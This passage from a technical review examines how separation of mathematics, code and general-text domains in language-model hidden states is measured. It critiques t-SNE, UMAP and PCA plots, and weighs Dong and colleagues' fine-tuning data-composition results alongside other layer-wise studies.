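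Here $K$ is the number of groups, $\bar d(C_k)$ is the average distance between texts in group $k$, and $\bar d(C_k, C_m)$ is the average distance between a text in group $k$ and one in group $m$. Randomly shuffled labels give a GDV of about 0, and two groups of equal size give −1 when each has shrunk to a single point. Schilling and colleagues also computed the GDV for two round clouds of points whose centres were one unit apart in each of two directions. It was −0.72 when each cloud had a standard deviation of 0.2, and −0.14 when the standard deviation was 1.

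With three domains, the GDV cannot reach −1. Even three groups that have shrunk to equidistant points score about −0.87. Because the GDV averages over pairs of groups, it can still be −0.71 when mathematics and general text coincide exactly and only code lies apart. The silhouette score is less likely to miss such an overlap because it uses the nearest other group, but reporting each pair of domains separately is safest.

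**Nearest-neighbour agreement** is the share of a text's closest neighbours, often the closest ten, that come from its own domain. With three equally sized domains, chance gives about a third. The measure depends only on the order of the distances, so it can reach 100% whether the gap between two domains is narrow or wide. It also does not capture the shape of the groups. *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports that two neighbour-based measures gave the same value to a pair of round blobs and a pair of intertwined spirals, although a straight line can separate the blobs but not the spirals.

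**Held-out probe accuracy** comes from training a linear probe on some of the texts and testing it on the rest. The split is needed because a probe, like linear discriminant analysis, can normally fit any labels on its training texts. A probe can find a boundary that depends on only a small part of the vector, but it misses groups that no flat boundary can divide. In tests from *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers*, linear measures gave an XOR pattern, where each group occupies two opposite corners of a square, a lower separability score than random points.

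Accuracy also has a ceiling, so a probe that is right every time at layer 2 cannot show that the domains are further apart at layer 20. Small test sets add noise. With 60 held-out texts, getting one more text right or wrong changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

Schilling and colleagues object to using accuracy to measure a hidden layer, because the researcher has to insert and train a new output layer, and the result then describes the altered network. The objection is weaker for language models, because researchers usually train probes on saved hidden states without changing the model. Accuracy still depends partly on the probe and its training, whereas the GDV's only setting is the choice of distance.

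A probe and distance-based scores can give very different results. For example, suppose each vector has 100 columns, all with a standard deviation of 1. One column is always +1 for code and −1 for prose, and the other 99 vary at random. A probe that learns to use the informative column is always right. The average distance is about 14.1 within a domain and 14.2 between domains, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.01 and a GDV of about −0.01. A text's nearest neighbours come from its own domain only somewhat more often than chance. The results differ because the distance-based scores measure how much of the total variation goes with domain, which is very little here, while the probe tests whether the domain can be recovered at all.

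### Gaps that t-SNE exaggerates

The proof by Bergam and colleagues mentioned earlier relies on the fact that a constant $c$ added to every squared distance cancels in t-SNE's neighbour probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + c)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + c)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\,\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

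The perplexity depends only on these probabilities, so the same width $\sigma_i$ still gives the requested perplexity. The remaining steps of t-SNE are unchanged.

Take two groups in which any two texts from the same group are 1 unit apart and any two texts from different groups are 3 units apart. Adding 99 to each squared distance has this effect:

| | Within a group | Between groups | Silhouette score |
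|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 1 | 3 | (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67 |
| Squared distance | 1 | 9 | |
| Squared distance plus 99 | 100 | 108 | |
| New distance | 10 | 10.39 | (10.39 − 10)/10.39 = 0.04 |

The original and new datasets give the same t-SNE plot. The groups are clearly separate in the original data, but in the new data a text is only 4% further from the other group than from its own.

Bergam and colleagues show more generally that, for any dataset and any way of grouping it, there is an "impostor" dataset that has the same t-SNE plots but a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. They built an impostor from gene measurements of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

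If the data is first reduced with PCA, the constant no longer cancels exactly. Even with PCA, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots in Bergam and colleagues' test on 1,000 artificial points. UMAP has a related weakness. It subtracts the distance to each text's nearest neighbour when computing link weights, so a constant added to every distance, rather than every squared distance, cancels. UMAP drew the cell impostor much like the original, though some clusters changed position.

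t-SNE can be defended on the grounds that the impostor keeps every point's neighbours in the same order. In the worked example, each text is closer to every member of its own group than to any member of the other group, both before and after the change, so nearest-neighbour agreement is 100% in both cases. The plot correctly shows a consistent difference between the groups and loses only the strength of that difference.

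Ignoring the constant can even be useful. Suppose hidden states vary slightly in each of 4,096 columns for reasons unrelated to domain, and this adds 99 to the average squared distance between texts. If the columns vary independently, the amount added is nearly the same for every pair of texts, with a standard deviation of about 2. t-SNE removes most of this unrelated variation and recovers a group difference that barely shows in the silhouette score. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant may help to filter out noise. In real hidden states, however, many columns vary together and a few vary far more than the rest, so the amount added can differ considerably from pair to pair and change which texts are neighbours.

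### Small changes that alter the whole plot

When all the points are almost equally far apart, t-SNE can turn tiny differences in distance into large ones in the plot. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, all the same distance apart, and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the change, t-SNE produced very different plots. They prove that if t-SNE can produce a layout from some dataset, it can also produce that layout from data this close to having no structure. They designed the changes to have this effect, and ordinary noise is unlikely to produce any particular one of these plots. But distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar, so the problem can also occur in real data.

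Adding one point to a dataset can make its clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added a single point at the average of the other 400, the plot no longer showed the two clusters.

This works because, in many dimensions, the squared distance from the average to a typical point is only about half the squared distance between two typical points. The average therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and takes up much of the probability that would otherwise link points in the same cluster. PCA showed the two clusters with or without the extra point. The effect on t-SNE persisted with 5,000 points. Adding a single point changed the UMAP plot less, but adding several could change it considerably.

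The t-SNE plot was harder to distort when Bergam and colleagues used real texts, 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with vectors from RoBERTa, an older language model. Halving the plot's silhouette score took 220 added points, placed between the topics. In a plot of hidden states, short or boilerplate texts whose vectors lie near the overall average could plausibly have the same effect.

Distant points have the opposite problem, since t-SNE tends to place them among the other points. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles left the topic clusters intact. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 fraudulent users, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the others. A corrupted file in a code dataset could therefore go unnoticed in the code cluster.

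### Groups that the plot hides

PCA, by contrast, can only shorten the distance between two texts, because it drops dimensions. If the plot keeps the units of the original vectors, a gap between two groups is at least as wide in the full space as it appears. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be apart in the dimensions PCA dropped.

PCA can leave out the only direction that separates two domains, as in the earlier example of code and prose. Suppose the centres of the two domains are 2 units apart along that direction, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each, while two unrelated directions have standard deviations of 10 and 5. A two-dimensional PCA plot would then capture 99% of the variance without showing the difference between code and prose.

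A linear classifier can place its boundary halfway between the centres, 1 unit or 3.3 standard deviations from each, and label more than 99.9% of points correctly. The full-space silhouette score is little better than the plot at showing this separation. It is only about 0.02, because the two large directions dominate the distances between points.

With real texts, the first two components usually hold far less of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), plots 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, using vectors from a language model. The first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance, and the paragraphs formed a fuzzy cloud when plotted on them. In t-SNE and UMAP plots, the paragraphs formed many clusters with clear topics, including mathematics and video games. In a human genetics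 dataset from the same review, one group overlapped with others on the first two components but was separate on the third. Plotting later pairs of components is an easy way to look for such cases.

t-SNE is on firmer ground when clusters are strong. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues summarise, guarantee that it will show clusters that are round and far enough apart in the full space. Many real datasets do not meet those conditions, and researchers have found well-clustered ones that t-SNE fails to show even with reasonable settings.

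A study of personality questionnaires suggests that UMAP can hide groups inside a language model too. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) ran 60 short statements through several models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and took the last-token state at each layer. Each statement belongs to one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. In the UMAP plots, the five traits were easiest to tell apart in the shallower layers and mixed more with depth.

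Linear probes could still easily recover the traits from the hidden states, even though the traits had blurred in the plot. Harada and Hamada trained each probe on 59 of the 60 statements and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every statement. Accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first fifth of the layers and stayed high through the last.

Harada and Hamada also report silhouette scores that fall in the later layers, but they calculated these scores from the two UMAP coordinates, not from the hidden states. The scores therefore measure the blurring in the plot without providing an independent check of it. The traits may or may not have moved closer together in the full space. The probes cannot settle this, since they only show that flat boundaries still worked.

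Each trait has only 12 statements, which makes the plots harder to interpret. At a common UMAP setting of 15 neighbours, every statement would be linked to some statements from other traits, however well the model distinguished the traits.

When expected clusters fail to appear, the cause may lie in the data or in the drawing. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the two by examining the links that t-SNE or UMAP computes before it places any points. They use two measures:

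- **Precision** is the share of a text's total link weight that goes to texts in its own group.
- **Recall** is the share of its own group that the text has links to.

Low precision means the groups are already mixed in the links, so a better layout will not separate them. If precision is high but the plot looks mixed, the layout caused the mixing. Precision tends to fall as the number of neighbours rises, so judging by precision alone would favour very small neighbourhoods. Measuring recall as well corrects for this, because a text with very few links reaches little of its own group, which may then break into fragments in the plot. Measuring both for the Big Five statements at every layer could show whether the blurring began in the links or only in the layout.

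### What size, gaps and position mean

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew. In one test, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but t-SNE drew both at about the same size. Equally compact patches of code and general text in a t-SNE plot therefore don't show which domain is more varied.

The gaps between clusters were nearly as unreliable. When there were three clusters of 50 points each, and one pair was five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well, but lower perplexities made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tried gave a good result. Adding more texts to each domain could therefore change the apparent gaps even if the model and the domains stay the same.

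t-SNE can also produce clusters from nothing. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot seemed to contain dramatic clusters. They recommend looking at plots with several perplexities, since clumps of this kind are typical of low values.

*Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a map of data analyses, ranks what readers can infer from a UMAP plot by how reliable it is. Closeness between individual points comes first, followed by cluster membership. Long distances can only be read loosely. Two far-apart points are unrelated, but they are not "twice as unrelated" as a pair half as far apart.

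Long distances in a plot may be unreliable even when read loosely. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, ranked cell types by their distance from one another, once in the full data and once in two-dimensional plots. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.4 or less. If mathematics appears closer to code than to general text in a UMAP plot, that is weak evidence about which domains the model represents most alike.

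The table compares what a reader can take from the two kinds of plot.

| Feature of the plot | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts close together | They may differ along directions left out of the plot | They are usually similar |
| Size of a patch | The group's spread along the two plotted directions | Mostly an effect of the method |
| Gap between patches | A real difference, at least as large in the full space | A likely difference of unknown size |
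| Overlapping patches | The groups may separate on later components | A classifier may still tell the groups apart |
| Position on the page | A place on two fixed axes, apart from arbitrary signs | No meaning |

### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP as evidence

Chari and Pachter's paper started a public argument about whether scientists should use these plots at all. The paper is about single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot each cell as a point. The data resemble a table of hidden states, with one row per cell and many columns.

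Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which measures the mismatch between the two lists, was consistently above 70%, so the lists typically shared fewer than about 14 cells.

Their results on mixing bear most directly on domain plots. They examined mouse embryo cells grown inside and outside the uterus, after a procedure meant to merge the two sets. The two kinds of cell were well mixed in the full space but looked more separate in the UMAP plot. After a different rescaling of the same data, the populations were completely unmixed in the full space but looked well mixed in the UMAP plot.

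Chari and Pachter also trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, to show how arbitrary the shapes could be. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant plot scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They conclude that such plots are "counter-productive" even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant results but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. Lause and colleagues looked at neighbours instead. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, compared with less than 62% in the elephant and two-dimensional PCA plots. The t-SNE and UMAP plots also recovered 15% to 40% of each cell's exact neighbours,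 while the other two recovered less than 5%.

The two sides report broadly compatible numbers, which show that most of a cell's neighbours in a plot are not its true nearest neighbours. Lause and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the cells that take their place are also close by and usually of the same type. This defence is reasonable for a domain plot, because readers want to know whether code lies among code, and it seldom matters which code samples are next to each other.

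They also found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full space. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide and perhaps not worth preserving. But t-SNE can exaggerate weak clusters, as Bergam and colleagues later proved, and that would also raise the score in the plot. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two silhouette scores alone. Full-space neighbour agreement and a held-out probe can at least show whether the groups differ consistently before they are plotted.

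The biological evidence has a weakness that does not apply to language models. Most of the cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, which could favour plots that emphasise clusters, although Lause and colleagues got the same result with simulated cells of known type. Domain labels normally come from the source of the text, so they are independent of the hidden states.

Both sides accept that two-dimensional plots distort distances, and both advise against using plot coordinates for further calculations. They still disagree about using the plots for exploration. De Bodt and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the reply to Chari and Pachter, compare these plots to microscopes and telescopes. The plots can reveal things nobody was looking for, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or, in one collection of abstracts, clusters of retracted papers. The researcher then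 has to test the finding by other means. De Bodt and colleagues write that a two-dimensional plot "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements". Damrich and Hamprecht, who later co-wrote that review, similarly warned in 2021 that their own analysis of UMAP did not guarantee that its plots are faithful.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that scientists often use dimensionality reduction plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to biased or spurious readings.

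A plot of mathematics, code and general text is usually used to confirm an expectation. The researcher picks the three groups in advance, colours the points by group and expects them to separate. Defending the plot as exploratory does not justify a claim that the groups separate. That claim needs measurements on the hidden states, which the researcher has already saved to make the plot. Repeating the measurements with shuffled labels shows how much separation chance alone would produce. The plot is useful for exploration when it shows something the researcher did not expect, such as a few "mathematics" texts in the middle of the code cluster that turn out to be Python solutions.

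## What was found when mathematics, code and general chat data were plotted together?

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published an early plot of mathematics, code and general chat data in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, their study of how to train chatbots. They used the plot to help explain why some kinds of training data interfere with each other. They also published detailed scores from their training runs, so readers can check the explanation.

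### The training problem

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on example questions and answers. A developer who wants one model to do mathematics, write code and hold a conversation has to combine data for all three. Dong and colleagues, who worked at Alibaba, wanted to know whether combining the data makes the model worse at each. They fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 33B), on three datasets:

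- **GSM8K RFT** has about 7,500 grade-school word problems with 110,000 worked solutions.
- **Code Alpaca** has 20,000 programming instructions with answers.
- **ShareGPT** has 86,000 exchanges between people and chatbots such as ChatGPT, and represents general ability.

The mathematics scores come from GSM8K's test problems, and the code scores from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The chat scores come from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10.

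Training on the datasets one after another made the models forget much of the earlier material. Dong and colleagues proposed dual-stage mixed fine-tuning (DMT) to reduce this forgetting. The first stage uses all the mathematics and code data. The second uses all the chat data plus a small sample of the first-stage data. In the main version, the sample is 1/256 of that data, or 430 mathematics examples and 78 code examples. With the 7B model, including the sample raised the GSM8K score from 32.6% to 41.9%.

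### The plots at layers 1, 15 and 31

Dong and colleagues sampled 100 queries from the datasets, ran them through the original LLaMA and a version trained with DMT, and compared t-SNE plots of the hidden states.

The paper describes layer 1 as "relatively chaotic" and layers 15 and 31 as clearer. In both later layers, the mathematics queries stood somewhat apart, while code and chat partly overlapped. The DMT model's plots had the same pattern.

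The pattern therefore existed before the model was fine-tuned on any of this data. It also changed little despite large changes in the model's abilities. A 13B model scored 14% on GSM8K when fine-tuned only on chat and 46% when fine-tuned with DMT, yet its layer-15 plot after DMT looked much like the original model's.

The appendix text names LLaMA-13B as the model in the three-layer figures, but the captions name LLaMA-7B. The captions are probably right, because Dong and colleagues call layer 31 the "ending layer". The 7B model has 32 layers, so layer 31 is the last or second-to-last, depending on whether the count starts at zero. In the 13B model, which has 40 layers, layer 31 would be only about three quarters of the way through. The main text also has a figure for the 13B model at layer 15, which it calls the middle layer, although that layer is only about 38% of the way through.

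Dong and colleagues also do not state which token's hidden state they used, or whether they averaged over tokens. They give no perplexity, starting positions or random seed for t-SNE. The three random seeds they do report are for choosing DMT training examples. It is unclear whether they drew 100 queries from each dataset or 100 in total. They report no silhouette score, probe accuracy or other measurement in the full hidden-state space.

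The unreported choice of token matters most for layer 1. Dong and colleagues used one prompt template in all their experiments, and it ends with a label for the assistant's turn. If they put the plotted queries in that template and took last-token states, all the vectors started out identical, so the plot at layer 1 should look disordered. Early layers don't always look disordered, though. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) applied t-SNE to exam questions in 14 high-school subjects and reports clear subject clusters at layer 2.

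### From overlap to conflict

Dong and colleagues argue that mathematics and chat data hardly conflict because they are so different "in the semantic space", while code conflicts more because it resembles some of the chat data. The plots seem consistent with this explanation, with mathematics to one side and code mixed in with chat.

The 7B model's scores give this some support. The first row of the table combines scores from three models, each trained on one dataset and tested on the matching ability.

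| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching dataset only | 49.1% | 18.4% | 5.88 |
| All three datasets mixed | 47.5% | 14.6% | 5.76 |
| All three mixed, with code and mathematics removed from ShareGPT | 49.1% | 17.7% | 5.80 |

Mixing the data lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.8 in code. With the 33B model, the drop was smaller in mathematics, at 1.2 points, but larger in code, at 7.9.

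The code scores are noisy, however. On a test of 164 problems, 3.8 points is about six problems, and a score near 20% has a standard error of about 3 points. Dong and colleagues also report inconsistent results for the 13B model. In one table, training on the mixture instead of code alone raises the score from 17.1% to 19.5%, while in another it lowers the score from 18.4% to 17.1%.

In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues trained the 7B model on all the mathematics and code data with different amounts of chat data, from 1/256 of ShareGPT to all of it. The GSM8K score stayed within a range of 1.3 points, which they take as evidence that mathematics and chat do not conflict. The HumanEval score varied by 1.8 points, which they call "noticeable fluctuations" and attribute to the code in ShareGPT. But 1.8 points is three problems, and the score did not rise or fall steadily as the chat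 data increased, so these runs can't show that chat data affects code and mathematics differently.

The 7B model showed little sign of the harm to chat that one might expect from code if similar data conflict. Its MT-Bench score stayed between 5.76 and 5.84 when Dong and colleagues kept all of ShareGPT and varied the mathematics and code together. The 33B model's chat score fell from 6.63 to 6.07 when they mixed in everything, but that run added mathematics and code at once, so we cannot tell which of them caused the drop.

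A bigger problem for the explanation is that the effect of mixing depends on the amount of data. With 1/256 of each dataset, mixing raised the 7B model's HumanEval score from 5.5% to 11.4%. With 1/16 of the data, it raised the 33B model's score from 22.0% to 26.8%. With all the data, it lowered both models' scores. The original model's hidden states are the same no matter how much data researchers use later, so the overlap in the plot cannot by itself explain why mixing helps with a fraction of the data but hurts with all of it.

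### Removing code and mathematics from ShareGPT

Dong and colleagues tested the role of the code inside ShareGPT more directly. They labelled its examples with an automatic tagger and removed every one whose tags contained "code" or "math", which reduced the dataset from about 86,000 examples to 63,000. They then repeated the mixed training, with the results shown in the last row of the table above. They do not name the model used for these results, but the scores fit the 7B one.

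Training on the filtered chat data raised the HumanEval score from 14.6% to 17.7%, recovering about five of the six lost problems. The GSM8K score recovered almost completely. This training result is the study's best evidence that particular examples in ShareGPT caused the conflict.

Filtering also made the dataset about a quarter smaller, and Dong and colleagues did not remove a random quarter for comparison. Their runs with different proportions provide a partial check. Cutting ShareGPT to a quarter of its size, a much larger reduction, raised the HumanEval score only to 15.9%. This suggests that the content of the removed examples matters more than their number, though the difference between 15.9% and 17.7% is again only three problems.

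The distance explanation fits the mathematics result less well. Under that explanation, mathematics should have been safe because it lies far from chat. But its small loss disappeared with the filtering, which suggests that the mathematics inside ShareGPT had caused it. Dong and colleagues suggest that ShareGPT's code and mathematics differ in distribution from the two specialised datasets and act as noise. If so, the problem comes from mixing different kinds of examples of the same skill, and it would arise whether ShareGPT as a whole lay near GSM8K in a plot or far from it.

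With less data, filtering ShareGPT could lower the code score. At 1/64 of each dataset, mixing raised HumanEval from 9.1% to 14.6% with the unfiltered ShareGPT, but only to 11.0% with the filtered version. At that size, the training set had 312 examples from Code Alpaca and 1,344 from ShareGPT. If about a quarter of the ShareGPT examples concerned code or mathematics, they may have been useful extra training data. At 1/256, filtering made no difference to the code score.

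### Training in sequence

Dong and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the three datasets one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order of training | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics, chat | 31.4% | 15.9% | 5.72 |
| Mathematics, code, chat | 29.7% | 15.9% | 5.65 |
| Code, chat, mathematics | 48.2% | 9.8% | 4.70 |
| Chat, code, mathematics | 48.2% | 7.9% | 4.59 |
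| Chat, mathematics, code | 37.6% | 15.9% | 3.79 |
| Mathematics, chat, code | 26.5% | 16.5% | 3.68 |

The model usually did best at whatever it had learned last. Dong and colleagues note that code performance suffered when code and chat came first, and suggest that the similarity between the two made the forgetting worse. But mathematics came last in both of those orders. When chat came last, the code score on HumanEval stayed at 15.9%, close to the scores with code last. Training on mathematics, which stood apart in the plots, harmed code performance more than training on chat did.

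Mathematics scored 48.2% when its data came last in training and about 30% when chat data came last, so its distance from chat in the plots did not protect it either. In these runs, overlap with chat data seems to have protected an ability more than it interfered with it, possibly because the code in ShareGPT continued to train the model on code.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) also has results that go against the distance explanation. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mathematics dataset lowered its average score on general tests from 66.9 to 64.2, while fine-tuning on a code dataset at the same learning rate raised the average from 68.9 to 71.5. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning, not open conversation, so this is not an exact test of Dong and colleagues' claim. Still, if code is closer than mathematics to general text, the closer dataset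 improved general performance and the more distant one reduced it.

### What the three colours contained

One simpler explanation for the plots is that ShareGPT contains code. Filtering out code and mathematics removed about 27% of the dataset, so a random sample of 100 ShareGPT queries would include roughly 27 on those subjects. Even a model that separated programming perfectly from everything else would place some "general" points among the code points. Dong and colleagues had the filtered dataset but did not plot it. Plotting it would have shown how much of the overlap came from mislabelled points.

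Another is that they plotted queries and not answers. A Code Alpaca query is usually an instruction in plain English, such as a request to write a function that sorts a list, and often includes no code. ShareGPT queries are also requests to an assistant, while GSM8K queries are short word problems about everyday quantities. The plots may therefore show a split between requests and word problems. Plotting the answers could give a very different picture, since Python code looks very different from conversation.

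GSM8K is also a narrow sample of mathematics, with no proofs, little notation and a single level of difficulty. Its queries could form a tight group simply because they are similar in length, wording and structure. A set that included algebra, geometry and questions about theorems might spread out or overlap with the other domains. The comparison did not use datasets matched for format, so it cannot separate the effect of style from that of subject.

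The sample is small too. If 100 was the total number of queries across all three domains, each domain had about 33. At a perplexity of 30, a common setting, each query would have had about as many effective neighbours as there were queries in its domain. Dong and colleagues show only one sample, so readers can't tell how much the overlap would change with another.

### Newer models

A direct repetition of the plot in a newer model is hard to find. Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *TRACE*, which used the same mathematics and code datasets but replaced chat with MedQA, a set of medical questions. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in three ways and used t-SNE to plot its last layer after each. Joint training mixed the datasets, sequential training used them one after another, and their own method, TRACE, found the parameters most important for each task and updated only those.

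After joint and sequential training, the domains lay close together and overlapped. Mathematics and medicine were the most mixed after sequential training, so mathematics did not stand apart there as it had for Dong and colleagues. After TRACE, the three domains formed distinct clusters. The fine-tuning method clearly affected this plot, whereas DMT had left the original pattern largely unchanged. The studies differ in model, layer and third domain, and any of these could explain the different results.

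Han and colleagues treat the overlap as a picture of forgetting. Their scores support this only in part:

| Training | Silhouette score | GSM8K | HumanEval | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.214 | 38.0% | 34.8% | 67.7% |
| Sequential | 0.215 | 26.0% | 32.9% | 65.8% |
| TRACE (range of two versions) | 0.394 | 81.3–85.0% | 73.2–75.6% | 67.6–69.3% |

TRACE had the clearest separation and performed best, but joint and sequential training differed by 12 points on GSM8K despite having almost the same silhouette score. The comparison cannot show that separation improves performance, because it covers only three models and TRACE may have caused both. The figure's caption also does not specify whether the silhouette scores were calculated from the plot's coordinates or from the full vectors.

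*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) covers ten newer models from the Llama and Qwen families and includes mathematics, code and general questions. It measures how tree-like the arrangement of token vectors is within each prompt. A code prompt and a mathematics prompt could have equally tree-like arrangements and still lie far apart, so these measurements neither confirm nor contradict the older plots.

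Newer training experiments suggest no fixed rule for whether code conflicts with other data. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared fine-tuning on code, on natural language and on an equal mixture, across 14 models. Code alone or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) found that a balanced mixture of code data improved average question answering in all six models tested, while its effect on mathematics and code generation varied by model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models on code, mathematics and general data and also found that some benefits held for every model and others did not. The conflict that Dong and colleagues measured in LLaMA may therefore depend as much on the model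 and the datasets as on how close the domains are.

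## Do other studies find the same change from early to late layers?

Dong and colleagues saw little order at layer 1 of LLaMA and clearer groups at layers 15 and 31. Some other studies also find groups that sharpen with depth, but others find groups that blur, and one finds clusters in the early and late layers with mixing in the middle. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers coloured their points by different properties. For example, a layer can mix the Chinese and English versions of a problem while keeping different problems apart, so its points would look mixed if coloured by language and grouped if coloured by problem.

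### Domains at the last layer

In 2020, Aharoni and Goldberg showed that sentences form groups by domain even when the grouping method uses no labels. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and similar files. For each sentence, they averaged the last-layer hidden states of its tokens. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a chosen number of overlapping oval clouds, and assigned each sentence to a cloud.

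To score the clusters, they labelled each one with its most common domain and counted the share of sentences that matched. This share, called purity, reached 87.7% with five clusters, 89.0% with ten and 89.9% with 15. (Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, because smaller clusters are easier to keep pure.)

Vocabulary explains a good part of this. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 53.7% with five clusters and 73.4% with 15. Numbers also caused clustering errors. Of the 597 sentences from other domains placed in the software cluster, 340 contained numbers. This could be a problem when one of the domains is mathematics.

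The best scores came from BERT and RoBERTa, which process text in both directions. GPT-2, a left-to-right model like LLaMA, reached 70.3% with five clusters after PCA but only 37.8% on the full vectors. Aharoni and Goldberg used only the last layer and left the others to future work, so their result does not show how domain clusters change across layers.

### The same problems in five languages

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) varied the language of their texts while keeping the content fixed. They used GPT-4 to translate the GSM8K word problems and three sets of logic puzzles from English into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. They then ran every version through Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and saved the last-token state at each layer.

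They then plotted the layers with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. The problems clustered by language in the layers near the input and output, and the languages mixed in the layers between. The three methods distort distances differently, so their agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the plotting method.

Shao and colleagues also measured cosine similarity in the full space. Between versions of the same problem in two languages, similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the end. In Llama, the Chinese and English versions of one set of logic puzzles had an average similarity of 0.58 at the first layer, 0.85 at the thirteenth and 0.36 at the last. But between different problems in the same language, similarity dipped in the middle and rose towards the end.

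The middle layers therefore look mixed only when the points are coloured by language. If the points were coloured by problem, the same vectors would be best separated in the middle layers. All the GSM8K problems are mathematics, so the mixing doesn't suggest that mathematics blends with other domains in these layers.

Shao and colleagues put the answer options before the question to make the similarity pattern more pronounced. They also used last-token states, and Chinese and English questions normally end in different question marks, so punctuation may contribute to the early clusters. They suspect that differences in tokenisation explain why the similarities vary so much at the first layers.

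### Task types before and after instruction tuning

Further training can change where groups appear. In *Layer by Layer* (not the paper of the same name by Skean and colleagues), Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) compared Llama 2 7B with a version they had fine-tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 60 datasets written as instructions. Flan's datasets fall into 12 types of task, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis.

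In t-SNE plots of last-token states, coloured by task type, the base and tuned models looked alike at layer 1. Between layers 10 and 15, the tuned model's task types formed more distinct clusters than the base model's, and the clusters became more pronounced in the later layers up to layer 32.

Zhao and colleagues supported their reading with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs. For each model, they computed the dot product between every pair of inputs, giving a table $K$, and centred it. CKA measures how well two such tables match:

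$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_1 K_1)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_2 K_2)}}$$

The researchers compared the tuned model with specialist models, each trained on a single task, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. In layers 1 to 9, the tuned model resembled the specialists less than the base model did on many tasks. In layers 10 to 15, the tuned model closely resembled all of the specialists. The researchers concluded that the early layers build representations shared by all tasks, layers 10 to 15 make the transition to task-specific ones, and the remaining layers refine them.

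However, they calculated CKA separately for each task, so it shows whether two models arrange the translation inputs alike, but not how far translation lies from summarisation. Only the plots provide evidence that task types move apart. Because each dataset had its own ten instruction templates, the plots can't show whether the inputs group by task or by instruction wording.

The transition may also be specific to tasks the model was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues tested seven held-out tasks, including mathematics problems, they could no longer identify transition layers. They did not fine-tune on code.

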